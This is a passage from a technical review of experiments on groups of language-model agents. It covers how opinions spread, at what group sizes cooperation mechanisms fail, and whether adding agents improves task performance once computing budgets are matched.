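In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) obtained a response function by fitting a rule to the changes of opinion they observed inside groups, rather than by questioning agents in isolation. They simulated more than 10,000 groups, nearly all with 32 agents and eight rounds of messages. Each group ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5 9B or Llama 3.1 8B. The agents chose between two answers to a maths problem, or said whether they agreed with a political statement.

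Links in these groups could be friendly or unfriendly, and each agent knew which messages came from agents it tended to agree with. In the fitted rule, an agent's next opinion depends on its own inclination on the question, the opinions of its friendly contacts, and those of its unfriendly ones. El and colleagues then tested the rule on new questions and new networks.

Always predicting "no change" would score 50%. The rule scored 75% to 86% when it predicted each round from the one before, and 61% to 77% when it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions alone. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because groups with identical agents, questions and links often ended differently. The rule was better at predicting how often each kind of ending occurred, such as a lasting split or a change of majority, with an average error of about three to five percentage points.

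El and colleagues also looked for a phase transition in the fitted rule by making its choices more random while keeping the number of agents fixed. Above a certain level of randomness, simulated groups stopped holding firm opinions. The rules fitted to the real groups were all below that level, which is consistent with the observation that agents began undecided and became firmer.

On maths problems, the majority switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. El and colleagues attribute this partly to agents with the right answer influencing others more strongly than agents with a wrong answer do. Fukushima reanalysed their public data and could not detect this difference in any of the four models, so the improvement may have another cause, such as the agents' own tendency to favour the right answer.

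### When a mechanism fails in a larger society

*Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* is the only one of the four studies designed around group size. It separates how often a piece of information reaches a decision from how much it changes the decision:

effect = (share of decisions reached) × (change in behaviour when reached).

If several kinds of information matter and do not interact, their effects add up. A researcher can often work out the first factor from the program that runs the society, and can measure the second by testing one agent.

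The clearest example is a simulation of gossip among simple programmed agents, in which any agent whose partner refused to cooperate told four others. In a society of 10, agents had heard relevant gossip before 75% of their decisions. In a society of 1,000, the figure was 1.3%, and gossip had almost no effect on behaviour. With a public record of refusals, the figure stayed near 93% at every size. The agents responded to what they heard in the same way throughout.

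The critical group size for gossip was proportional to the number of agents told multiplied by the number of rounds they remembered. Telling six agents who remembered for ten rounds gave the same critical size, about 63 agents, as telling three who remembered for twenty. The rule failed in an earlier version of the experiment, where each agent could store only 20 reports, so new reports may have replaced old ones before the agents were due to forget them. It held after the researchers removed the storage limit and changed how they defined failure.

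Other mechanisms failed at different sizes or not at all. Cooperation based on remembering a partner's last move collapsed as groups grew from 20 to 40 agents, because randomly matched partners rarely met again. Cooperation among fixed neighbours held steady in groups of 10 to 100,000 agents. As with percolation, the critical size depends on how agents meet.

The researchers also applied the method to another team's published simulation, in which agents had limited memory. The method correctly predicted the shape of the decline but underestimated the critical size by a factor of 2 to 2.5. The estimate is accurate enough for choosing which group sizes to test, but not for setting a safe maximum.

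There is less evidence from language models. The live tests used societies of only 8 and 64 agents, each with one agent programmed to refuse cooperation. Gossip led others to punish that agent or one another ten times in the society of 8, but it did not reach any of 945 decisions in the society of 64. In separate games without such an agent, language models gave to their partners almost every time until the final round, whatever the payoffs, so gossip had almost nothing to correct. A mechanism can therefore appear to fail at every group size just because the agents never misbehave.

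### What the studies varied

| Study | Agents per group | What the researchers varied | How the predictions did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima | 32 | Messages read, wording, starting opinions | Failed for Llama; right in 15 of 16 cases for Qwen |
| Baumann and Starnini | 1,000 | Links, post, number of initial sharers | Close match if the number of contacts is included |
| El and colleagues | 32, with one test at 64 | Links, questions, models | Scored 61% to 77% over eight rounds |
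| *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* | 10 to 100,000 programmed agents; 8 and 64 language models | Group size, reach and lifetime of messages | Critical size 2 to 2.5 times too low on another team's model |

None of the four studies has predicted a critical group size for language-model agents and then confirmed it by running groups above and below that size. Fukushima's setup could be used for such a test if someone first measured a statement's bias, then held α at 1 and raised the group size from 32 to more than 460.

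### How far members explain the group

The results suggest that a group's behaviour can sometimes be predicted from its members. When agents answer short questions and see only a few numbers or messages, careful tests on single agents can show where a group will tip. But the tests have to be the right ones, and Fukushima's failure shows that even a researcher who knows the theory can leave out something decisive.

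Predictable behaviour can still be emergent in the sense Krakauer and colleagues use. Fukushima's model tracks only the share of agents with the right answer, not which agent holds which opinion. If such a short description can predict a group's behaviour, the group meets part of Krakauer and colleagues' test for emergence.

The forecasts also concern opinions, sharing and cooperation, and provide little evidence about new capabilities. The groups in *Physics of Agents* did improve on maths problems, but the agents had to answer immediately, and the study did not compare the groups with single agents that used the same number of tokens.

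Longer tasks make the response function too large to measure. Doubling an agent's memory in the naming game from five encounters to ten would raise the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. A coding agent that works for a day has too many possible histories to list, so researchers would have to guess which features of a history matter, and could easily guess wrong. Tools make measurement harder still, because an agent that edits a shared file can affect others without sending a message.

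Predicting a mixed group's behaviour requires a response function for each model, measured with messages from the other models. El and colleagues tested one mixed group, with 32 agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their rule, refitted to this group, scored 80% to 82% when predicting the next round. Over all eight rounds of the maths problems, it scored 67%, while a simpler mean-field rule that ignored the links scored 71%. The test used a single network and changed both the models and the group size at once, so it cannot show the effect of either change.

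All of these forecasts assume that an agent keeps the same response function while the group runs. An agent that revises its goals partway through a job, or learns from earlier jobs, would break that assumption. The company that supplies the model could also break it by changing the model without notice. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* reports that one commercial model went from giving to an unknown partner about 60% of the time to 93% within days, under the same model name.

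## Experiments on task performance as agents are added

Grading a group's work is a better way to measure its collective capability than recording its opinions. Several studies have varied the number of agents and graded what they produced. One, first posted in 2024, is the source of the claim that performance rises along an S-shaped curve as groups grow to more than 1,000 agents.

### MacNet

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces MacNet, a system in which agents improve a piece of work as it passes through a network. Each node holds an agent that writes, and each link holds a critic agent that reads the latest version and tells the next writer what to change. After at most three exchanges, the writer passes on the new version but not the conversation, so later agents have much less to read.

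The researchers tried six topologies: a chain, a star, a tree, a layered network, a full mesh, and a random network made by removing links from the mesh. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5. They answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam, solved short programming problems, developed larger software, and wrote sentences that had to include certain concepts. The researchers averaged the scores on all four tasks into one measure of quality.

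The networks ranged from 1 to 64 nodes, doubling at each step. The figure of more than a thousand agents applies to the mesh, where 64 nodes and the 2,016 links between them make 2,080 agents, nearly all of them critics. A chain of 64 nodes has only 127 agents. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off at around 16 nodes, or 136 agents in a mesh.

Qian and colleagues call this "collaborative emergence". They say it happens at a much smaller scale than emergence in single models, which needs at least a billion parameters. But agents and parameters are different units, so this comparison means little.

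They described the rise with the formula

quality = δ + γ / (1 + e^(−β(log V − α))),

where V is the number of nodes, δ is the starting level, γ is the total gain, α sets the midpoint and β sets the steepness. Each topology has its own four values. Four adjustable numbers for seven network sizes leave a lot of freedom, and other smooth curves might fit about as well.

### What the S-curve shows

The slow start may come from the choice of axis. The formula uses the logarithm of V, so each step along the curve doubles the network's size. The table uses β = 1 and a midpoint at eight nodes, chosen only for illustration.

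| Nodes | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling | Added per extra node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | – | – |
| 2 | 20% | 9 points | 8.9 points |
| 4 | 33% | 13 points | 6.7 points |
| 8 | 50% | 17 points | 4.2 points |
| 16 | 67% | 17 points | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 80% | 13 points | 0.8 points |
| 64 | 89% | 9 points | 0.3 points |

The gains from each doubling of the number of nodes start small, grow and then shrink again, which gives an S-shaped curve. The gains from each added node shrink from the start, as in ordinary saturation, unless β is above 1, in which case they also start small. Even then the curve is smooth, so it describes a crossover and doesn't identify a size at which the network begins to work differently.

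Qian and colleagues' explanation does not require such a change either. They counted the kinds of issue critics raised in the software task and found about a dozen in networks of up to eight nodes and several dozen in larger ones. As in the ten-part job at the start of this reference, more attempts make a rare success more likely, whether or not the agents interact. In a mesh, the number of exchanges grows with the square of the number of nodes, so rare issues soon come up.

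The agents' work also increased 7.5 times in length as the network grew from 1 node to 16, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scores favour longer answers.

Another problem is that the average across the four tasks rose even though scores on one of them fell. With about four nodes, the random network scored 69% on MMLU, compared with 35% for a single agent that reasoned step by step. But on the short programming problems, the single agent scored 61%, while the six kinds of network scored between 37% and 55%. Since a single agent could already do part of every task, the S-curve shows an improvement in quality, not a new ability.

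### One to eight agents

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* tested every group size from one to eight agents. The agents took turns in a group chat for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then gave the final answer. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, but each had its own personality, beliefs and area of expertise.

Groups based on the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, only got worse as agents joined. The paper concludes that a model must reach a certain level of ability before collaboration helps, which would be a threshold in model ability rather than group size.

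The paper describes a rise to a peak and then a decline for the larger models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. The table shows four of the subjects for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Subject | One agent | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 59% | 25% |
| Abstract algebra | 53% | 25% |
| College computer science | 57% | 27% |
| Philosophy | 94% | 75% |

Each question had four options, so eight agents did about as well as guessing on the first three subjects. Philosophy scores fell to 61% with four agents and then partly recovered. On a test of general facts, scores varied between 14% and 33% without a clear trend. The paper gives two different peaks for physics, at four agents and at seven.

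The decline is much better supported than the peak. The researchers asked 17 questions per subject and repeated each run three times, for a total of 51 answers per group size. In formal logic, Llama fell from 30 correct answers to 13. One of the clearest peaks came from Qwen2.5 72B in algebra, when the researchers padded the conversations with filler so that every group read the same amount of text. It got 31 answers right (61%) with two agents, 37 (73%) with four and 33 (65%) with eight, but chance could easily produce differences of that size.

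One transcript shows how a group can lose track of a calculation. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 gave a polynomial a value divisible by 5. They checked 0 and 1 correctly, but then one agent tested 2 in a different polynomial and nobody noticed. None of them tried 3 or 4, and the group answered that 0 was the only solution, although 4 is also a solution.

The paper suggests that in algebra and logic a single wrong step invalidates the steps that follow, while in philosophy correct answers repeated by several agents can outweigh the mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) also found that groups did worse than single agents on planning tasks with dependent steps, even with computing budgets held fixed.

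The steepest drop in score between neighbouring group sizes came in a second system, where agents could debate more freely. Llama 3.1 70B scored 75% in algebra with four or five agents and 50% with six. If that drop held up with more questions, six agents would be a critical size, but one at which the group loses ability.

### Larger groups that split into camps

In *Flag Game*, a study from NTT Research and Harvard, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) found a different problem in groups of 4 to 128 agents. The agents try to identify which of 28 flags is hidden. Each agent sees a randomly placed piece covering one-sixteenth of the flag. A program repeatedly picks two agents, and one tells the other which country it suspects and why. Each agent remembers the last eight messages it received, and larger groups get proportionally more exchanges.

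A group reaches consensus in this study if 85% of its agents name the same country. It is split if it has no consensus and at least two countries are each named by a quarter of its agents. Pavlova and Tanaka also tried stricter and looser cut-offs, and the ranges below cover all of them. Every agent ran on GPT-4o.

| Agents | Correct consensus | Wrong consensus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50–53% | 26–34% | 13–24% |
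| 8 | 47% | 5–24% | 26–45% |
| 16 | 50–53% | 0–11% | 18–45% |
| 32 | 42–47% | 0% | 32–55% |
| 64 | 37–42% | 0–5% | 34–55% |
| 128 | 38–41% | 0% | 57–59% |

The average share of agents with the right answer was highest with 16 agents. But correct consensus was as common with 4 agents as with 16, and the drop between 16 and 128 was roughly five runs, out of about 40 at each size. Shaw therefore overstates the result in *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, the laboratory's summary for businesses, by saying that beyond 16 agents "every additional agent cost more and delivered less". There is much better evidence that the kind of failure changes, from agreement on the wrong country to a lasting split.

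The split arises because some pieces of a flag are misleading. The right-hand sides of the French and Peruvian flags are both white and red. An agent that sees blue can rule out Peru, but one that sees only white and red may settle on Peru and keep saying so. In one set of runs with the French flag, a group of 4 agents lacked decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

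Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model has three kinds of agents: those whose piece of information points firmly to the truth, those whose piece points firmly to a rival answer, and those who are unsure and copy others. In their main example, an agent has about a 29% chance of being the first kind and a 16% chance of being the second. The chance that a group has firm believers on both sides is 34% with 4 agents, 69% with 8 and 93% with 16. Such a group stays divided because neither side can convert the other.

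These probabilities change gradually, and Pavlova and Tanaka describe the boundaries between their regimes as crossovers. Their model explains the splits better than it explains the peak. It produces a peak in average accuracy, at 32 agents, only when they average over the different mixes of evidence in the actual runs, and not when the mix is fixed.

Larger groups were harder to correct. When the researchers gave one agent in eight a piece that clearly identified the flag, average accuracy improved by 40% in groups of 8 and by about 17% in groups of 128. However, Pavlova and Tanaka consider a split less dangerous than agreement on a wrong answer, because a split group still contains agents with the right answer and a group that agrees may not.

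Communication mattered as well as size. In groups of eight where every agent saw all the others' answers, changing one line of the prompt, about how much weight to give those answers, raised accuracy from 54% to 81%.

### Web-development teams

The most efficient team size may not be the one that produces the best work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on software projects, known for observing that adding people can slow a project down.

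Token use per agent fell as teams grew, reached a minimum at around eight agents for most applications, and then rose. Total token use rose throughout. Wu and colleagues call the team size at this minimum optimal, but token use per agent is a poor measure of how well a team works, because an agent that did nothing would use hardly any tokens and so lower the average.

The study measured quality only when comparing different systems. Its own system, in which a coordinator assigns work to specialists, completed 84% of the required functions, while an older multi-agent system called MetaGPT completed 51%. The new system used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT. In a separate comparison, it completed 86% and Claude Code, a coding agent, completed 82%. Neither comparison varied the number of agents, so the study cannot show how team size affects the finished applications.

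### Why output can peak

Computer engineers ran into a similar problem when they added processors to a machine. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a formula for it that he had proposed in the 1990s. The output of N processors, compared with that of one, is

N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1)).

Here a represents work that the processors cannot share, such as anything they must queue for, and b represents the extra work of keeping each pair of processors consistent. If b is zero, output levels off at 1/a. Otherwise it peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) and then falls, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of processors.

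The same calculation can be made for agents. With a = 0.05, output compares as follows:

| Agents | Output with b = 0.001 | Output with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| 31 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 15.4 |
| 128 | 5.4 | 17.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.9 | 19.6 |

With b = 0.001, the peak is near 31 agents, which together do the work of about nine. A group of 1,024 would get less done than one agent. The peak is also broad, with 16 agents and 64 agents doing almost the same amount of work, so an experiment with few runs could easily misplace it.

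*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives an example of agents needing more coordination as their group grows. When the number of agents based on OpenAI's o3-mini doubled from 10 to 20, the group completed 82% more tasks, but messages per task rose from 4.4 to 5.9. For GPT-5-mini, the same change cut the study's measure of efficiency from 95% to 30%.

A hierarchy reduces b by linking each specialist only to a coordinator, but it raises a because the specialists must wait for the coordinator. If b falls from 0.001 to zero and a doubles to 0.1, output never declines as agents are added, but it can't exceed ten times that of one agent. A group of 31 then produces 7.8 times as much as one agent, instead of 9.0 times. In this example, a hierarchy produces more only in larger groups.

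A shared board lets an agent write a note once instead of sending it to everyone, but it does not reduce the reading. If a hundred agents each post one note and read all the others, they still do 9,900 readings in total. The board lowers b only if agents read selectively, for example by searching for notes about their own part of the job, but then they may miss something important.

Gunther's formula describes how much work gets done, not whether the work is correct. It suits teams slowed by messages and meetings. It cannot explain why agents answer an algebra question wrongly or disagree about a flag, because those results come from what the agents tell one another.

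### A thousand agents on one program

The strongest evidence that large groups can keep improving comes from a Microsoft Research paper, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026). *Agensh* gave agents six hours to rebuild existing programs from scratch, without internet access. The tasks were the five hardest of the 200 in ProgramBench, and each result's score was the share of tests it passed. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

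The system has no coordinator. Each agent chooses a piece of work, announces it, settles any overlap by message, checks its code, and merges it into a shared copy of the program. It also sends all the other agents short notes about its findings and the work it has claimed.

| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
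| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

Scores rose with group size, although the last eightfold increase in agents added only four points on pandoc. The average over five programs improved fastest between 8 and 32 agents, so the curve again looks S-shaped when group size is plotted on a log scale. The groups had equal time but used different numbers of tokens, so some of the gain may come from using more tokens.

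If pandoc's score rises with the amount of work done, Gunther's formula gives a rough limit on b. A group of 1,024 agents can produce more than a group of 128 only if output peaks above about 360 agents. With a = 0.05, that requires b to be below 0.000007, less than a hundredth of its value in the earlier example. It is plausible that b is this low because programs divide into parts that agents can write and test separately, and because the software that stores the shared copy detects conflicting edits.

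Zhan and colleagues report new forms of cooperation at each group size. Eight agents agreed on how their parts should fit together. With 32, several agents reviewed the same contribution and withdrew their approval when another found a fault. With 128, agents began to pick reviewers with relevant experience and reused a procedure that two of them had worked out. With 1,024, several agents specialised in merging other agents' work, and an agent that needed help could contact several of these specialists and choose the first to reply.

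All the agents had the same instructions, so nobody assigned these roles. This meets part of the test for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues propose. But the instructions did tell agents to divide the work, resolve conflicts and merge their results. A larger group also has far more exchanges in which an observer could find a given behaviour, so one first seen at 128 agents may also occur in smaller groups. The observations also do not show how much the roles contributed to the scores. Forbidding agents to specialise and checking whether the scores fell would help show this.

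### Whether larger groups succeed where all smaller ones fail

None of these studies shows a task that every smaller group fails and larger groups reliably complete. In most of them, a single agent or a group of four already has some success, and adding agents changes how much. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of 8 agents scored about 95% and groups of 64 scored about the same, so the tasks were too easy to show a threshold above eight. A second set of experiments, in which agents organised themselves, found no significant change between 64 and 256 agents, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups stayed idle.

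A deadline can create a threshold, however. Zhan and colleagues measured progress on pandoc at intervals. The group of 128 agents had passed more than 30% of the tests after 30 minutes, the group of 32 by the 60-minute check, and the group of 8 by the 90-minute check. The single agent was still below 30% after two hours but finished above it after six. The threshold for passing 30% of the tests is therefore between 32 and 128 agents with a 30-minute deadline, and between one and eight with a 90-minute deadline. With a six-hour deadline there is no threshold, because a single agent is enough.

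Researchers could use Zhan and colleagues' runs to test for new capabilities more strictly. They could list the individual tests that a larger group passed and every smaller group failed, then repeat the runs to see whether the same tests stayed on the list. Scoring whole programs would be less useful at present, because no group, from 1 to 1,024 agents, rebuilt pandoc completely.

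## Experiments that hold the computing budget fixed

A large group can do more before a deadline partly because it uses more tokens. Unless researchers give unlinked agents the same token budget, they can't tell whether a larger group's lead comes from cooperation or from extra attempts or longer thinking.

### How much a debate costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates the problem with results from an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, in which five agents answered a question, read one another's answers and then answered again. Across 14 pairings of a model with a test, one agent was right 67.0% of the time on average, and the debate was right 71.5% of the time. But a vote on the five agents' first answers, before they had read anything, was right 74.7% of the time. On average, the group would have done better to stop and vote. (Debate still beat the vote in six of the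 14 pairings and tied in one.)

The vote was also much cheaper. Suppose N agents debate for T rounds. Every agent reads the question and writes an answer in each round, and from the second round on it also reads the other N − 1 answers from the round before. Let r be the answer's share of the tokens in a single independent attempt. The whole debate then costs as much as

NT + (T − 1)N(N − 1)r

independent attempts. With three rounds and r = 0.2, a debate among five agents costs as much as 23 attempts, one among ten costs as much as 66, and one among a hundred costs as much as 4,260. A debate among a hundred agents that beats a vote among a hundred therefore proves little, because the debaters used more than 40 times as many tokens.

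### Gains and losses by type of task

The largest controlled comparison is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). Its preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describes 260 combinations drawn from nine models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising agents: a single agent, agents that worked alone before a program joined their outputs, a coordinator with specialists, a debate among equals, and a coordinator whose specialists could also talk to each other. The table gives average accuracy for the single agent and for the best and worst kinds of group.

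| Task | One agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | about 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The results ranged from a relative gain of 81% to a relative loss of 70%, and the average effect of using a group was close to zero.

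The difference between finance and planning comes from how well the work divides. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A planning task in Minecraft might be to craft a stone wall, which a single agent can do in three steps: look up the recipe, put the stone in place, and craft. The groups had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. They used up their computing budget on messages about the task.

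The researchers gave groups and single agents the same cap on total steps and the same average number of reasoning tokens, but the groups still took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns. Any benefit from the extra turns went to the groups, so their losses are more convincing than their gains. The study also did not compare the groups with a majority vote, because it joined the outputs of agents that worked separately without checking which answer was most common. The financial result therefore shows that a group can beat one agent, but not that it can beat several agents working separately.

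### The turning point at 45%

Kim and colleagues also report a threshold. When a single agent already gets more than about 45% of a benchmark right, adding agents tends to make the result worse. They derived this figure from a formula fitted to all 260 combinations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's accuracy, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, which the researchers convert to roughly 45%. (The average single-agent score was 46.6%, so a point slightly above average should be a little higher than that.)

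This threshold is a level of model skill at a task, not a group size, and it helps show which tasks are worth giving to a group. A task can cross it when a developer switches to a better model without adding any agents. The change there is gradual because the formula describes a straight line that passes through zero, so groups should do slightly better than one agent just below 45% and slightly worse just above it.

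The study has much less evidence on group size. Its main experiments used at most four agents, and the number of agents had no significant effect of its own. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, groups based on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating groups based on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* leaves open whether much larger groups could specialise or organise themselves in useful ways.

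The evidence for the 45% threshold also has weaknesses. The rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 pairings (94%) of a model with a software or command-line benchmark, but each score came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The 260 combinations also come from just six benchmarks, and when the researchers allowed for this, the part of the formula that produces the threshold was no longer statistically reliable. The finding that groups score higher on tasks where single agents score higher remained reliable, but it does not require a threshold.

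The table also contains exceptions to the threshold. Debating groups did slightly better than single agents on office tasks, even though single agents averaged 63%. On command-line tasks, where single agents averaged only 34%, groups with a coordinator scored almost a fifth lower. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which is a fair description.

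### A re-analysis of nine studies

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same turning point in published results from nine studies, which covered 516 multi-agent configurations. He fitted separate lines below and above a possible break, and found no break at 45%. He gives three reasons why such a threshold is hard to establish. Scores near 100% leave little room for a group to improve. A high single-agent score may reflect an easy benchmark or a particular family of models, so accuracy may not be the cause. And if the single agent had more resources than the group, the group's loss doesn't show that coordination failed.

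The re-analysis included only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all from the two benchmarks where each score was based on 20 tasks. Many of its other comparisons involve plain question answering, so it could have missed a real turning point in Kim and colleagues' wider data. Its result is evidence against a universal threshold but provides little evidence on whether 45% is a useful rule for the tasks they tested.

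Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also describes how a turning point might arise. Suppose a round of discussion makes a wrong agent right with probability a and a right agent wrong with probability b. If a share p of agents start out right, that share changes by

a(1 − p) − bp,

which is zero when p = a/(a + b). With a = 9% and b = 11%, the break-even point is 45%. Agents that start at 30% gain three points in the first round, and agents that start at 60% lose three. Group size does not appear in the formula. Nobody measured a and b in Kim and colleagues' groups, so the match with 45% comes only from choosing numbers that fit.

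*PACE* mainly checked whether groups still do better than a fair baseline. It credits a group with a gain only if the group beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. It rules out a gain if a baseline did at least as well with no more resources than the group. Groups beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons where the original researchers had also tried independent sampling, but in 53 of these they did not beat the sampled answers. Across 474 comparisons with sampled or budget-matched baselines, groups scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and were ahead in 26%.

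These figures do not show how often groups help in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not search the literature systematically, six of the nine studies set out to question the benefits of groups, and one of them supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Most of the individual differences were small enough to be noise. The more important finding here is how many apparent gains depended on a weak baseline.

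### When one agent gets all the thinking

One of the nine studies, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), matched budgets especially closely. It gave a single agent and five kinds of group the same number of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as identifying a film before answering a question about its director.

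With 100 thinking tokens, too few for a useful chain of reasoning, groups usually did better than single agents. *PACE* reports an average lead of 7.7 points for two of the five group designs. With 500 tokens, the single agent led by about 1.2 points, and with 1,000 to 10,000 tokens it led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. It led even on questions where single agents scored far below 45%. On the harder of the two tests, for example, a single agent based on Qwen3 30B scored 25% with 500 tokens, while the five group designs scored 18% to 23%.

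Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the other test, its debating groups scored 66% with 500 tokens, compared with 60% for one agent. But Gemini's budget setting was not a strict limit. A single call tended to show much less reasoning than requested, while a group's several calls showed more in total, so extra reasoning may explain some of the groups' lead.

Tran and Kiela give a general argument for why a single agent should outperform a group. Let C be everything a single agent can read, and let M be the messages that a group produces from C. An agent with C could write the same messages and apply the group's rule for turning M into an answer, so the best possible use of C is at least as accurate as the best possible use of M. C may also contain information about the answer that M leaves out.

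Real models do not make the best possible use of what they read. They overlook details in long or cluttered documents, so a group that filters the material first could still do better than a single agent. Separate agents can also help by doing more reasoning. The argument also assumes that one agent has access to all of C, so it does not apply when the agents hold different facts.

### Three levels of success

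He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, tested both situations with what they call an equal-budget ladder. They divide the number of tokens a group writes by the average number that one independent agent writes, which gives the number of independent agents, n, that the same budget would pay for. The group then has three bars to clear:

| Level | The group is more accurate than |
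|---|---|
| 1 | one independent agent |
| 2 | a majority vote among n independent agents |
| 3 | pass@n, the chance that at least one of n independent agents is right |

A group can't clear the third bar just by choosing well among independent answers. Suppose n agents answer a question separately and some rule picks one of their answers, such as a vote, a comparison of how confident the agents are, or a judge that reads all their reasoning. Whenever the chosen answer is right, at least one of the n answers is right, so pass@n also counts a success. The rule's accuracy therefore can't be higher than pass@n.

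A group that beats pass@n therefore has a collective capability, because it must have found right answers that its members would not have found separately on the same budget. A group that falls short of pass@n can still be useful, because pass@n assumes that someone can always recognise the right answer. Where no one can, a group that beats the vote may be the best option available.

Pass@n is also at most n times the chance that one agent is right. If a single agent is right 5% of the time, pass@6 cannot exceed 30%. Level 3 is therefore easiest to reach on questions that agents can almost never answer alone.

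### When every agent sees the same facts

Groups did badly on the ladder when all their members had the same information. Four agents based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 90% on graduate-level science questions, whether they debated or shared a message board. Neither setup was reliably better than one agent, and pass@n with the same computing budget was about 95%.

He and colleagues also tested three published multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using a 9-billion-parameter model and up to 16 agents. None reliably beat the equal-budget vote, and larger groups did not clearly change how the designs compared with it. On a web-research test, a debate among eight agents scored 18 points lower than the vote. On the science questions, the debate went from 0.5 points below the vote with four agents to 2.2 points above it with 16, a change that could easily be due to chance.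 Only adding a reviewer to choose among the members' answers reliably improved results, and the reviewer that helped most consistently was the larger 27-billion-parameter model.

### When each agent holds part of the facts

The results changed when the agents held different facts. HiddenBench is a set of 65 decisions, each with three options. The facts that every agent can see favour a wrong option, but the facts that individual agents hold favour the right one when combined. He and colleagues gave these decisions to groups of four agents, each with 27 billion parameters.

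| How the agents communicated | Accuracy | Pass@n at the same cost | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | 37% | 70% | 2 |
| Debate, two rounds | 69% | 70% | 2 |
| Debate, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84% | 73% | 3 |
| Forwarding only their own facts | 96% | 65% | 3 |

Groups that forwarded facts beat pass@n by 31 percentage points. They also beat it by 16 and 18 points with two other models from the same family. On the message board and in the short debate, agents mostly passed on conclusions they had drawn from incomplete facts, and the others adopted those conclusions without seeing the facts behind them.

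He and colleagues counted only the tokens that agents wrote, which favours groups that read a lot. This advantage probably does not explain a lead this large. In related runs on the same decisions, even 21 independent agents had a pass@n of only 80%.

A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94%, almost as much as the best groups, which is a better reason for caution. The group had an advantage because the experimenters had divided the facts. When one agent can have all the facts, these results provide little reason to use four.

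Dividing the facts among agents also does not guarantee that they will pool them. In a similar test in *PACE*, five agents based on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose among four candidates after each had seen part of the evidence. After debating, they chose correctly 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence was right 93% of the time. Every agent mentioned everything it alone had been told to consider in only 6% of cases.

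The debate still did much better than a vote that used nearly the same amount of computing. The vote was right 1% of the time because each agent's evidence pointed to the wrong candidate. But when the experimenter replaced the debate messages with ones about other questions, the agents were right 25% of the time. So when facts are split among agents, a debate can beat a vote just by disturbing their first impressions, even if they learn nothing from one another.

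### Hubs and trained groups

Some groups found their own way to bring the facts together. In one version of HiddenBench, each agent could read only one message but could give this allowance to another agent. In about a third of runs with the 27-billion-parameter model, one agent became a hub by collecting enough allowances to read every fact. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy across all runs from 50% to 68%.

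Nobody assigned the hub, though the researchers supplied the tool that made it possible. The groups used as much computing as about 21 independent agents but reached only level 2. In a related set of runs, roughly two-thirds of the tokens went on waiting and negotiation. A group whose hub the researchers chose in advance scored 86% with about half the computing. Only one of the six models tested formed hubs often. All these groups had four members, so the difference came from the model rather than group size, as it does with the 45% turning point.

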